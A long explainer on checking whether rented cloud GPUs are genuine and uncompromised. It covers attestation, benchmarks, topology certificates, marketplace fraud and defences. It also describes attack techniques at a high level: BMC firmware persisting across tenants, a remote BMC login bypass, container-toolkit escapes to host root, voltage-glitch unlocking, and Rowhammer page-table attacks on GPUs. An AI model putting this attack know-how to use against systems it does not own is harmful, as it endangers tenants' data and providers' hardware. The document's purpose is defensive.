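# Detecting compromised GPUs in rented cloud hardware: firmware tampering, cryptojacking and hidden workloads

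## The parts of a rented GPU server and who can inspect them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but training and running AI models needs the same kind of arithmetic. Many organisations that do this work rent their GPUs from a cloud company, which owns the servers, keeps them in a data centre that customers cannot enter, and charges for the time used. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats and Their Impact on AI*, written by Huq, Lin and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, lists the advantages of renting: no large upfront purchase, capacity that adjusts to demand, and access to the newest chips.

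A customer who rents a GPU server has to take a good deal about the machine on trust. Someone may have altered its firmware, the low-level software that makes each hardware component work. Someone may be using it to mine cryptocurrency without permission (cryptojacking). The GPU may also be running a hidden workload, meaning any computation unknown to a party entitled to know about it. Cryptojacking is strictly a kind of hidden workload, but defenders usually treat it separately because mining repeats one small calculation endlessly and leaves a more regular trace than most other work.

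The tenant who rents a GPU and the provider who owns or operates it both have an interest in knowing whether it has been compromised, and sometimes so does an outside verifier, such as a regulator or auditor. What each can find out depends on how the server is built and how much of it the provider hands over to the tenant.

### From the chip to the network

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's guide to its DGX H100 server lists eight H100 GPUs with 640 GB of GPU memory in total, two ordinary processors (CPUs), four switch chips that connect the GPUs to one another, ten network cards, and a small management computer with its own network port. Newer generations keep most of this layout.

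The GPU chip is at the bottom and shares a package with its own fast memory, 80 GB on each H100. That memory holds a model's weights and the tenant's data while the GPU works on them. A small flash memory on the same board holds the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA (2022) lists the flash memory on the H100 card as 8 megabits, or one megabyte. The VBIOS stays in place when the power goes off, and reinstalling the operating system does not change it.

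The GPU also contains a management processor, the GSP, which runs its own firmware. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, this firmware comes as files with the GPU driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, and the driver uses it by default on every GPU generation since Turing (2018). A clean installation of the operating system and driver therefore replaces the GSP firmware but not the VBIOS. Before the GSP firmware runs, another processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the code that loads it. NVIDIA publishes little about these internal processors. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the start-up sequence from the open part of the driver, forum posts, patents and their own experiments, and they label some steps as speculation.

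NVML, the library that reports a GPU's power draw, temperature and utilisation, sits above the driver. The command-line tool nvidia-smi gets its figures from NVML. A power figure the tenant sees has typically passed through the GSP firmware, the driver and NVML, so anyone who controls one of those layers may be able to falsify it.

The driver runs inside an operating system, which may run directly on the server or inside a virtual machine. Virtual machines run on top of a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among them. In the GPU's ordinary mode, according to Gu and colleagues, the administrators of the physical server can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, including data that a tenant's virtual machine has put there. Confidential computing, a mode in which hardware shuts the provider's software out of protected memory, blocks most of this access.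 The IBM-led team measured the difference by reading every register address on two H100s, about four million reads on each. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the addresses returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document most registers, so nobody outside the company can tell what all of those 1,042 contain.

The management computer, called the BMC (baseboard management controller), can control the server while the main operating system is off. On the DGX H100, it keeps running when fewer than three of the six power supplies work, although the rest of the machine cannot start. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, an administrator can install new firmware from the server's operating system or through the BMC, and the second method needs only the BMC's network address, a user name and a password. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update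 Steps* shows that a single command to the BMC updates the VBIOS, the GPU switches and several other parts together. Someone with the BMC password can therefore install GPU firmware without logging in to the tenant's operating system.

The remaining parts move data. NVSwitch chips link the GPUs inside the server, and network cards link the server to others. According to NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the software that configures the switches, the four switches on an H100 server appear in the operating system's list of devices. The two switches on the later B200 server do not appear there, and Fabric Manager reaches them through a network chip instead, so a tenant who counts devices needs to know which generation it has rented.

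Nearly all of these parts have firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, from March 2026, lists more than twenty components with their own version numbers, including power supplies, solid-state drives and the chips that relay signals between boards, so checking the VBIOS alone covers only one of them.

### What each form of rental hands over

**Bare metal** gives the tenant the whole physical server, with no provider hypervisor beneath the tenant's operating system. Carne's *First principles baking security into the cloud* explains that on Oracle's bare metal servers, only the customer's code runs, and the customer may reconfigure the hardware and rewrite the firmware. Oracle keeps its own controls on a separate computer attached to the server. All of the server's network traffic passes through that computer, so Oracle can observe and filter it.

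Even a bare-metal tenant may not keep the same machine. Under Oracle's *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*, a server that stays stopped for more than 48 hours restarts on different physical hardware, with a new serial number and possibly a different version of the start-up firmware. A tenant who compares these details with earlier records will therefore see changes even if there was no attack.

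**A virtual machine with a whole GPU** gives the tenant an operating system and direct access to one or more complete GPUs. The tenant installs the driver and runs NVML, while the provider controls the hypervisor and the BMC. Access to the switches varies. Ubicloud, a cloud company, describes giving one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the switches, or giving each virtual machine one GPU with its fast links turned off. In a third arrangement, which OpenNebula uses in its cloud-management software, the provider manages the switches from a separate virtual machine, and tenants see only their GPUs.

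**A slice of a GPU** is a share of one chip. On the H100, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide the hardware into as many as seven isolated portions. With time-slicing, several virtual machines instead take turns on the same GPU. NVIDIA supports only time-slicing when virtual GPUs exchange data through the switches on its eight-GPU boards. The provider's software divides the GPU in both cases, so a tenant can examine its own share but learns little about the other tenants.

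**A container** is a package of programs that shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. The tenant chooses what goes into the container. The provider installs the operating system and the GPU driver, so every NVML reading the tenant takes comes from the provider's software.

**A marketplace host** is a machine whose owner offers it through a website that matches owners with renters. The rental is often a container, but it differs in its provider, which may be a small business or a single person. The tenant may know nothing about where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

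### The suspect changes with the case

If the firmware on a rented bare-metal server has been altered, the obvious suspect is the previous tenant. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium changed the BMC firmware on a rented bare-metal server, returned the server, and later received it again with the change still in place. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* attributes the weakness to providers who do not rewrite the BMC firmware between customers. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells firmware monitoring tools, but Carne cites the same demonstration as a reason Oracle wipes and reinstalls firmware after each tenant. He says Oracle's cloud was not affected.

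Intruders are not bound by any contract. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used BMC software that let an attacker bypass the login remotely, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Huq and colleagues call cryptocurrency mining by far the most common motive for taking over cloud GPUs. Their risk table rates mining malware as high in likelihood and medium in general impact, and GPU rootkits, malicious programs that hide on the GPU, as low in likelihood and high in impact. These ratings are the judgement of four security researchers, not counts of incidents, but they suggest that a defender with little time should look for mining malware first.

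The provider can also be a suspect. According to Gu and colleagues, confidential computing assumes that an adversary who controls the physical server may install a different VBIOS, change the GPU's settings through the BMC, or detach a GPU from one customer's virtual machine and attach it to another's. A more ordinary concern is that a provider sells exclusive use of a GPU and secretly runs other work on it.

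The current tenant may also be hiding a workload, either from the provider if the contract forbids mining, or from a regulator if the law requires developers to declare large training runs. Most work on a rented GPU is private, and the provider has no general right to know what it is. A workload counts as hidden only if a rule or agreement entitles another party to know about it, so a training run can be hidden from the regulator even if the provider knows about it.

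The choice of evidence depends on who is suspected, because the suspect is sometimes the party best placed to take a reading. A provider that suspects its bare-metal tenant gains little from readings taken by software the tenant controls, and a tenant that suspects its provider gains little from a power log from the provider's own meter.

### Four kinds of evidence

In attestation, the GPU uses a secret key set during manufacture to sign a report on its identity and firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100's report contains the device's identity, measurements (cryptographic hashes) of the VBIOS and other firmware, and the current security settings. Anyone can check the signature without access to the machine. Data-centre boards without a particular external security chip cannot attest their firmware, according to an NVIDIA notice, though they still refuse unsigned firmware at start-up.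 Firmware hashes also do not reveal what program the GPU is running, so a GPU with untampered firmware could still be mining cryptocurrency.

Software readings are the figures from NVML and similar tools. They are easy to collect often and relate directly to what the GPU is doing. But as described above, each figure is only as reliable as the layers beneath it.

Out-of-band measurements reach the observer without passing through the server's operating system. They can come from a power meter in the rack, traffic counts at the network switch, the BMC, or the H100 card's side connection for management, which does not depend on the driver. Some of these sources are more independent than others. The BMC often relays figures from the GPU's own sensors and firmware, whereas a rack meter measures the current directly. However, the rack meter usually gives one total for a whole server, so it cannot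 show which of eight GPUs drew the power.

Behavioural tests run a known task on the GPU and compare the result with the performance expected of the advertised hardware. NVIDIA lists the H100 card's peak memory bandwidth as 2,000 GB per second. If a test measures half of that, the card is a different model, it is faulty, or something else is using it. The result doesn't show which, but the test needs no privileged access and is often the only check available to a container tenant.

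Who can obtain each kind depends mostly on the form of rental. On hardware that supports signed reports, the usual position is as follows.

| Form of rental | Signed reports | Software readings | Out-of-band measurements | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Tenant; provider between rentals, or through the BMC on some boards | Tenant; provider only if the tenant installs its monitoring program | Provider | Tenant; provider between rentals |
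| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Tenant; provider as for bare metal | Tenant; provider can read raw registers, unless confidential computing is on | Provider | Tenant; provider between rentals |
| Slice of a GPU | Provider; tenant on some platforms | Provider for the whole GPU; tenant for its own share | Provider | Tenant, within its share |
| Container | Provider; tenant if the host passes the request on | Provider; tenant through the provider's driver | Provider | Tenant; provider |
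| Marketplace host | Machine's owner; tenant if the host passes the request on | Machine's owner; tenant through the owner's driver | Machine's owner | Tenant; the marketplace, by renting the machine itself |
| Any form, for an outside verifier | A copy from tenant or provider, with a signature to check | A copy, taken on trust | Its own meter, if the provider lets it install one | By renting the machine, or by having the tenant or provider run the test |

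These entries vary by contract. Some providers give bare-metal customers a login to the BMC, and a large customer may negotiate access to rack power data. Confidential computing helps the tenant, but only on the combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and mode listed in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

### Recall and false alarms

A signed report usually shows whether the firmware measurements match the vendor's list. The other kinds of evidence give patterns that somebody has to interpret, and the interpretation is sometimes wrong. Two figures measure these errors: recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches, and the false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that it flags by mistake.

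Suppose a provider rents out 1,010 GPUs, of which 10 are mining and 1,000 are doing legitimate work. Its detector flags 8 of the miners and 50 of the others, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. But only 8 of the 58 alerts are real, about one in seven, and if the provider cut off every flagged customer, it would cut off 50 honest ones. Mining is so rare in this fleet that even a small error rate on legitimate work produces more alerts than the miners do.

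## Checking that the GPU is the model advertised

Container and marketplace tenants often cannot get a signed report from the hardware, so they rely mainly on behavioural tests to check that the GPU is the model advertised. It makes sense to run these tests on the first day, before the machine holds any valuable data.

### Why the reported name is not enough

nvidia-smi gets all its readings through the driver, including the GPU's model name, serial number and other identifiers, so a dishonest provider that installed the driver can make it display a different model name. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) starts from this problem, assuming that a provider or reseller may substitute a different GPU, or supply the right one at first and move the job to another later.

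Some data-centre GPUs can prove their identity with a device certificate, which is much harder to fake (see "Verifying firmware by attestation"). On other cards, the tenant has to infer the model from its performance.

### The first-day test

1. **Record what the machine reports.** The tenant notes the full model name, the identifiers, the VBIOS version, the power limit, and the total and free memory. "H100" alone is too vague: Lium, a GPU rental marketplace, lists the H100 80GB HBM3, H100 NVL and H100 PCIe as separate models. The tenant then fills nearly all of the memory with data and reads it back. A host could make up for missing GPU memory with the server's main memory, but the reads would be far slower.
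2. **Measure the speeds.** Copying large blocks within GPU memory gives the memory bandwidth. Multiplying large matrices, in more than one number format, gives the compute rate. Copying data between the server and the GPU, and between GPUs if there are several, gives the interconnect speed. On an eight-GPU server the tenant should test all eight.
3. **Compare the results with the data sheet.** Published figures are theoretical peaks, so an honest card falls a little short. The hardware reviewer niconiconi, in *All GB/s without FLOPS*, measured 1,355 GB/s on a card with a theoretical 1,493 GB/s, a gap of 9%. That is one card and one kind of test, but a gap of a third would be hard to explain in the same way. Results from a machine the tenant already trusts make an even better yardstick.
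4. **Repeat the tests over time.** The tenant reruns the same code on several days and at irregular hours, and keeps the temperature, clock speed and power draw with each result. One good run on the first morning cannot rule out a later swap.

NVIDIA sells the H100 both as a PCIe card, which fits a standard slot, and as an SXM module, which sits on a special board and draws more power. It rates the PCIe card at 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the SXM module at about 3.35 TB/s. If a rented "H100" steadily measures close to 2 TB/s, that fits the PCIe card and is about 40% below what the SXM module should reach. Because of this difference, reviewers have to say which version they tested. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*, for example, lists SXM specifications for the H100 but uses mostly PCIe measurements for comparison.

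The tenant has not necessarily been cheated, since the PCIe and SXM versions are both H100s and the contract may not say which one it covers. The compute rate helps confirm that the card is the PCIe version, which is also slower at compute. If the compute rate matches the SXM version and only the memory bandwidth is low, another program may be using the memory. The links between GPUs are weaker evidence. SXM servers connect their GPUs through switches, but a provider such as Ubicloud may turn those links off when it rents out a single GPU.

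### Innocent shortfalls and undisclosed sharing

A slow result has several possible causes, and most of them are not fraud. The pattern across repeated tests often narrows them down.

| Cause | Typical pattern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power cap | Compute rate low but steady, memory bandwidth close to normal | Power limit, power draw and clock speed during the test |
| Heat | Normal speed at first, then a decline as the card warms up | Temperature and clock speed in the first minute and after half an hour |
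| A slice the tenant knowingly rented | Less memory and speed than a whole GPU, or speed that varies as other tenants take turns | The plan the tenant bought |
| A different model | Every result steady and close to another model's data sheet | The data sheets of the likely substitutes |
| Undisclosed sharing | Speed that changes from hour to hour while temperature and power limit stay the same, or memory already in use at the start | Repeat tests at irregular hours |

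Power caps can change results a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* describes a firmware modification that speeds up matrix multiplication. Users who applied it to the RTX 3090 reported gains of 25% to 67%, with the lowest from cards capped at 225 W. A provider may have good reasons to set a cap, such as limited cooling or power in the rack, but it should tell the tenant.

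In a container, the power limit and temperature readings come from the provider's driver, as the model name does, so they can't prove that a slow card is genuine. A provider that passes off a weaker card could also display a low power cap to explain its speed. The tenant can request another machine of the same type and run the tests again. If the second machine reaches the expected figures, the tenant can keep it without finding out what was wrong with the first.

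Undisclosed sharing is harder to catch than a wrong model because the provider's other program slows the tenant's tests only while both are using the GPU. If the other program stops whenever the tenant's job starts, the benchmark results will look normal. Tests that use timing to measure how busy the GPU is can help (see "Checking GPU readings against independent measurements"). Starting a benchmark without warning after a long idle period also gives the other program less time to stop.

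### The topology certificate

Speed tests can distinguish GPU models but not two cards of the same model. A tenant who wants to know whether they still have the same card as last week needs something closer to a fingerprint. In a June 2026 preprint, Alpay and Alpay propose one that any tenant able to run programs on an NVIDIA GPU can take.

A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are blocks of computing cores. Every SM reaches the GPU's memory through a network on the chip, and the trip takes slightly longer from some positions than from others. The test program places a task on every SM, and the tasks take turns making chains of memory reads, in which each read must finish before the next begins, while the program counts the clock cycles. This produces a latency matrix, a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each memory location.

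A second program reduces the matrix to summary statistics and hashes them together with the test code and settings. The result is the certificate, which someone else can check without owning a GPU. Alpay and Alpay tested the method on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000.

The fingerprint was very stable within individual runs. During six hours at full load on the RTX 5090, the delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. All 358 snapshots had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. On the RTX PRO 6000, varying memory use between 60 and 90 GiB made almost no difference. These figures do not show whether the fingerprint stays the same after a reboot or with a new driver.

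The evidence that the fingerprint can tell cards apart is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in assigning delay patterns to the right GPU, but the 358 patterns, one for each SM, came from just two GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products with 170 and 188 SMs, so a tenant could tell them apart by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay did not test two cards of the same model, which is the case that matters for a swap. They rely on earlier fingerprinting research for the claim that such cards can be distinguished. Two cards are also too few for a useful estimate of the false positive rate.

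The certificate also includes evidence of the GPU's architecture. To collect it, the program reads locations spread over most of the memory and looks for groups of SMs with similar delays. The V100's SMs show no division. The H200's 132 SMs split into two groups of 66, and reads that cross between them take 31 cycles longer. The B200, which NVIDIA builds from two chips, splits into two groups of 74 with an extra delay of 30 cycles, more than 300 times the normal variation. These results separate three generations of hardware, with one example of each. Alpay and Alpay did not test an H100, and their results give no evidence that the method could tell a PCIe H100 from an SXM one.

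The last part concerns location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives 0.79 milliseconds after the request cannot come from more than 79 km away. Alpay and Alpay combined such limits from 168 measuring points around the world to place the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and reject all 11 false locations they tried. A less precise version with 30 measuring points could not rule out Reykjavik as the location of a machine said to be in Sofia.

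A host can delay its replies but cannot send them faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the responding machine is nearby, though a slow one proves little. The authors argue that the fingerprint stops a host from answering through a relay machine in the approved place, since the relay does not have the same GPU. In their B200 test, however, the timed replies came from an open network port rather than the GPU, so a relay could answer them and forward the GPU work elsewhere.

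A more basic limit is that the tests run on a machine the provider controls. A hash can show that nobody changed the results afterwards, but not that they came from the GPU in question. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check for cooperative hosts. It does not cover firmware, and they leave GPUs shared between tenants to other work.

### A mining card that behaves like an A100

Testing a card by its behaviour assumes that a cheaper card cannot perform like an expensive one. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX has weakened that assumption. The card, introduced in 2021 for mining Ethereum, uses the same GA100 chip as the A100 data-centre GPU, but NVIDIA disabled most of its memory, leaving 8 or 10 GB, and enabled only 70 of the chip's 128 SMs.

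In 2026 a free program called CMP Unlocker restored much of what NVIDIA had turned off, without any physical change to the card. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, it can raise the 8 GB version to 64 GB. A researcher known as Kate then disturbed the card's power supply during start-up, which let her rewrite factory settings that are supposed to be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that nine of her ten cards reached 80 GB and the tenth reached 64 GB.

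TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* says that the modified cards have 120 to 126 working streaming multiprocessors (SMs), compared with 108 on an A100. In one benchmark, a modified card made about 85.9 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, compared with 72.5 trillion for the A100. The benchmark did not use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix work in AI, so it is premature to claim that the card is faster than an A100.

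Tom's Hardware describes the best card as having the full feature set, but TechRadar says that NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is not fully working, and that Kate lists memory error correction and Multi-Instance GPU as untested. TechRadar's account is more specific, and it is safer to assume that these features do not work until someone shows that they do.

For someone renting an A100, this means that the right memory size and a high compute rate no longer confirm that the card is an A100. Memory bandwidth is also of little help, because even an unmodified CMP 170HX is close to some versions of the A100. The card's connection to the server is more revealing. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, gives results for eight unlocked cards rented in July 2026. They multiplied matrices at 162.7 trillion operations per second, but each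 exchanged data with the server at only about 1 GB/s, roughly a thirtieth of what an A100 can reach in a full-speed slot. Nobody has verified the post. Kate's cards can also connect faster after further physical changes.

A tenant should also test the features that a genuine A100 has, including error correction and, where the server is wired for it, NVLink. They should be suspicious of results better than a standard A100 should produce, such as a count of 120 SMs, which is more than a standard A100 has.

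The difference matters even if the card is fast. Tom's Hardware points out in its article on the software unlock that nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether the company disabled a given part of the memory because it was defective or because it wanted a cheaper product. A defective section could corrupt a long training run without any obvious sign, so a tenant with doubts should write test patterns to the whole memory and read them back several times.

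A rented consumer card may now exceed its data sheet specifications as well as fall short of them. The RTX firmware modification doubled one RTX 4090's peak rate for 16-bit tensor calculations, from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion per second, although an owner's matrix test improved by only 12% to 34%. Some RTX 2080 Ti cards have 22 GB of memory, twice the original amount.

### Fake GPUs on marketplaces

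Lium lists the CMP 170HX under the card's own name, which is honest. Renting it out as an A100 would be fraud, but none of the reports on the unlocked cards describes anyone doing that. Most documented marketplace fraud has had victims other than the renter.

The clearest case is io.net, a network that rewards people with cryptocurrency tokens for connecting their GPUs. In April 2024 its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that, by the company's count, about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that people were selling virtualised GPUs to use as fakes, and that someone had used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on the network's public list. The people faking GPUs wanted tokens,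 and neither article describes a customer who paid for one GPU and received another.

io.net looked for fake GPUs by sending heavy jobs to the machines it suspected and banning those that could not finish, according to community notes in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. The company's guide to its *proof of work* system describes a more regular check, in which each machine must solve computing puzzles that show whether its GPU is real and as fast as its owner claims.

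*Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) explains that GPUs do many calculations in parallel, and their results can differ slightly between runs even under controlled conditions. Giving two machines the same job and comparing the answers therefore fails as a check, because the answers may differ even when both machines have the advertised GPU. This is one reason to look at speed as well as answers.

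Chutes, a computing network whose hosts are anonymous, combines the two. Its program runs large matrix multiplications on the GPU, checks samples of the results, and estimates the GPU's speed and memory size from the time taken and the pattern of memory access. Chutes says this stops hosts from claiming a stronger GPU than they have, but the program is closed source, so outsiders cannot easily test that. Chutes also repeats some of its other checks at random times and removes any host that fails one. On Lium, the participants who score each machine, called validators, check its hardware specifications, run a test workload, and reject GPU models that are not on an approved list.

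Like the tenant's own tests, these checks can fail a hot or power-capped card and pass a well-disguised one. They also vary between marketplaces, and the renter may not know who owns the machine. When SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reviewed the marketplace Vast.ai, the first test rental was a container in Czechia from an unknown provider. It worked, but the review called reliability and performance unpredictable.

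## Where firmware can be altered, and by whom

A rented GPU can pass every speed test while running altered firmware, because the tests measure only performance. To alter firmware, an attacker has to write new code to a component, get it past any signature check, and have it stay there until the next customer uses the machine. A previous customer could do this on some components, but on others it would take the vendor's signing key or a flaw in the check.

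For most tenants, the BMC is the first concern. Attackers have exploited a BMC flaw in the wild, and in one experiment a change to BMC firmware persisted from one cloud rental to the next. The evidence for altered GPU firmware in data centres is much weaker. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that an ordinary GPU program can corrupt the memory of some cards and, on a few of them, take over the server. An attacker who controls the server can then try to change its firmware.

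### Where the code sits and what checks it

For each component, the table shows whether a method has been used in real attacks, demonstrated in a laboratory, or only alleged.

| Firmware | Where it sits | Signature check at start-up | Does a change last? | Who could make it | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Flash memory on the GPU board | The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature | Through reboots and new tenants, until someone rewrites the flash | Root user on the server, holder of the BMC password, anyone with physical access, NVIDIA | Owners modifying their own consumer cards |
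| GSP firmware | Files on the server's disk, which the driver loads into the GPU | A processor on the GPU checks the code that loads it | Until someone reinstalls the driver | Whoever controls the operating system, NVIDIA | Laboratory, on Arm GPUs that had no signature check |
| BMC | Flash memory on the server board | Depends on the server maker | Through reboots, disk wipes and new tenants, until someone rewrites the flash | Root user, holder of the BMC password, provider staff, server maker | Laboratory for altered firmware; in the wild for a flaw that gives control of the BMC |
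| Network card | Flash memory on the card | Newer models check a signature; older ones may not | As for the VBIOS | Root user on bare metal, provider staff, card maker | Laboratory, on older cards |
| Interconnect switch | Flash memory on the board that carries the GPUs | On H100 servers, a security chip beside each switch | As for the VBIOS | Holder of the BMC password, provider staff, NVIDIA | No attack on rented servers among the cases below |

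An earlier bare-metal tenant had root access (full administrator rights) and could run the same firmware update tools as the provider. An intruder who gains root can do the same. Provider staff can instead use the baseboard management controller (BMC). A distributor, refurbisher or repair shop may have had physical access to the board before the first rental.

Signature checks limit these people to installing images that the vendor signed, unless the check itself has a flaw. But old images are also validly signed, so someone could reinstall a version with a known weakness unless the component blocks downgrades. A tenant should therefore check the version number as well as the signature. Comparing the GPU's measurements with the vendor's RIM covers both for the parts that the report includes (see "Verifying firmware by attestation").

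The network card matters because it can usually read and write the server's main memory directly, without going through the processor. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device can reach, including a compromised GPU. Several of the attacks below can do more if the provider has not turned it on.

### A BMC that carries over to the next customer

In a 2019 experiment it called Cloudborne, Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and added a BMC user account. IBM's cleaning process removed the account but not the firmware change. IBM rated the problem low severity but said it would reinstall the factory BMC firmware, delete the logs and change the passwords between customers.

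This finding came from one provider and one server model seven years ago, so it is weak evidence about any particular cloud today. But reinstalling the operating system and wiping the disks still does nothing to the BMC's flash memory, so a provider has to clean it separately (see "Confirming a compromise and returning the machine to service"). A tenant can ask whether the provider does this after every rental and keeps a record.

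In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, baseboard management controller (BMC) software from AMI that several server makers build into their products. An attacker could bypass the login remotely or, through an internal connection to the BMC, from the server's own operating system. The internal connection matters most for bare metal, because a tenant has root on the server and doesn't need access to the provider's management network. An attacker who controls the BMC can switch the server off, change its firmware or damage it permanently.

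Eclypsium called this the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The entry has no details about the victims or whether the attackers left altered firmware behind, so the public evidence for lasting BMC tampering in the cloud still comes from laboratory research.

A signature check on the BMC helps only if the check is sound. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could install a modified image that the check accepted as genuine. In the same month, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced an update for the BMC on its DGX and HGX servers and for the HMC, a second management controller on the board that carries the GPUs. Patching only the BMC on such a server leaves the HMC without the update.

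### Firmware on the GPU itself

In August 2023 hobbyists released two tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that let owners of consumer NVIDIA cards install VBIOS files that NVIDIA's own update tool rejects. Most users wanted higher power limits on their own cards. The GPU can check the image again when it starts, so writing an unapproved file to flash memory doesn't guarantee that the card will run it.

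VBIOS changes are more likely on a marketplace host than in a large cloud, because the owner of a single consumer card has physical access to it, gains directly from a higher power limit, and may have modified it long before offering it for rent. A changed power limit does not threaten a tenant's data, but it can make the card unstable, and it means the VBIOS is no longer the one the manufacturer shipped.

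Genuine firmware can also have flaws that a tenant could exploit. The UAE Cyber Security Council circulated an alert about one in the VBIOS of NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper (H100-generation) servers. An attacker with only a tenant's access to the GPU could write to a location that the firmware should have protected, possibly putting the GPU out of service. The alert lists firmware packages from 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected and 1.6.0 as the fix. The flaw does not let a tenant install new firmware, but tenants on these servers have good reason to ask which package is installed.

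MOLE, an attack on the Arm Mali GPUs common in phones and small computers, is the closest thing to a public demonstration of malicious GPU firmware. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes how it works. A Mali GPU contains a small processor that schedules work and controls access to protected memory. The operating system loads this processor's firmware from an ordinary file when the GPU starts, and nothing checks a signature, so an attacker who controls the operating system can substitute other firmware. MOLE copied data out of the protected memory at more than 40 MB per second, and could also change an AI model's results without visible signs.

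Hasan's defence, FAARM, moves the firmware check to a more privileged layer of the device's software, which an attacker who controls the operating system can't change. That layer verifies the vendor's signature, compares the version with the last one it accepted, and locks the memory that holds the firmware so that an attacker can't swap the code after the check. In tests, the check took 1.34 milliseconds on average and blocked every substitution Hasan tried. However, the tests ran in a software emulation on Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, without a Mali GPU. They show that the logic works, but not whether real hardware can enforce the lock.

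Hasan writes that the weakness also affects cloud accelerators, but the demonstration was on a Mali GPU and depended on the missing signature check. NVIDIA's GPUs check a signature before loading the GSP firmware, so a copy of MOLE should fail on them at the first step. An attacker would need a flaw in NVIDIA's check or a signed firmware version with a weakness.

These cases are laboratory attacks, flaws in genuine firmware, and changes that owners made to their own cards. None involves malicious firmware found on a data-centre GPU in service, which fits the low likelihood that Huq and colleagues gave to GPU rootkits. The lack of such a case is weak evidence of safety, though, because NVIDIA documents little of its internal firmware and few people outside the company can look for a modified version.

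### From a container to the host

A tenant in a container starts without root on the server and shouldn't be able to alter any firmware. That depends on the container being isolated from the host, but GPU containers need an opening in that isolation, created by the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, so that programs inside can use the provider's driver.

In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a malicious container image reach the host's files. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete and a second one followed in version 1.17.4. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed another flaw, NVIDIAScape, which gave a container root on the host. NVIDIA fixed that one in version 1.17.8. These were demonstrations by researchers, but they needed little skill to repeat, since Wiz's example for the 2025 flaw was a three-line Dockerfile.

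The danger to a tenant comes mostly from other customers. On a shared server, one container escape can expose everyone's data and models. An intruder who gains root on the host can also try the BMC and VBIOS update tools, which could leave altered firmware for whoever rents the machine next. The tenant can ask for the toolkit version and whether each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine. If they do, an escape from a container stays inside that customer's virtual machine.

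### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker may not need a software flaw. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the rows beside it until some of their bits change. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on a GPU. It produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, after 30 hours on each section of memory tested. It also showed that such flips can make an AI model less accurate.

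Three attacks published in 2026 went much further by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use. A wrong bit there can give a program access to someone else's memory.

Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations in *GDDRHammer*. They found an average of 129 bit flips in each section of memory, compared with two in the earlier work, and nearly all the RTX A6000s they tested were vulnerable. Their attack gave an unprivileged program read and write access to all of the server's main memory. A second attack, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

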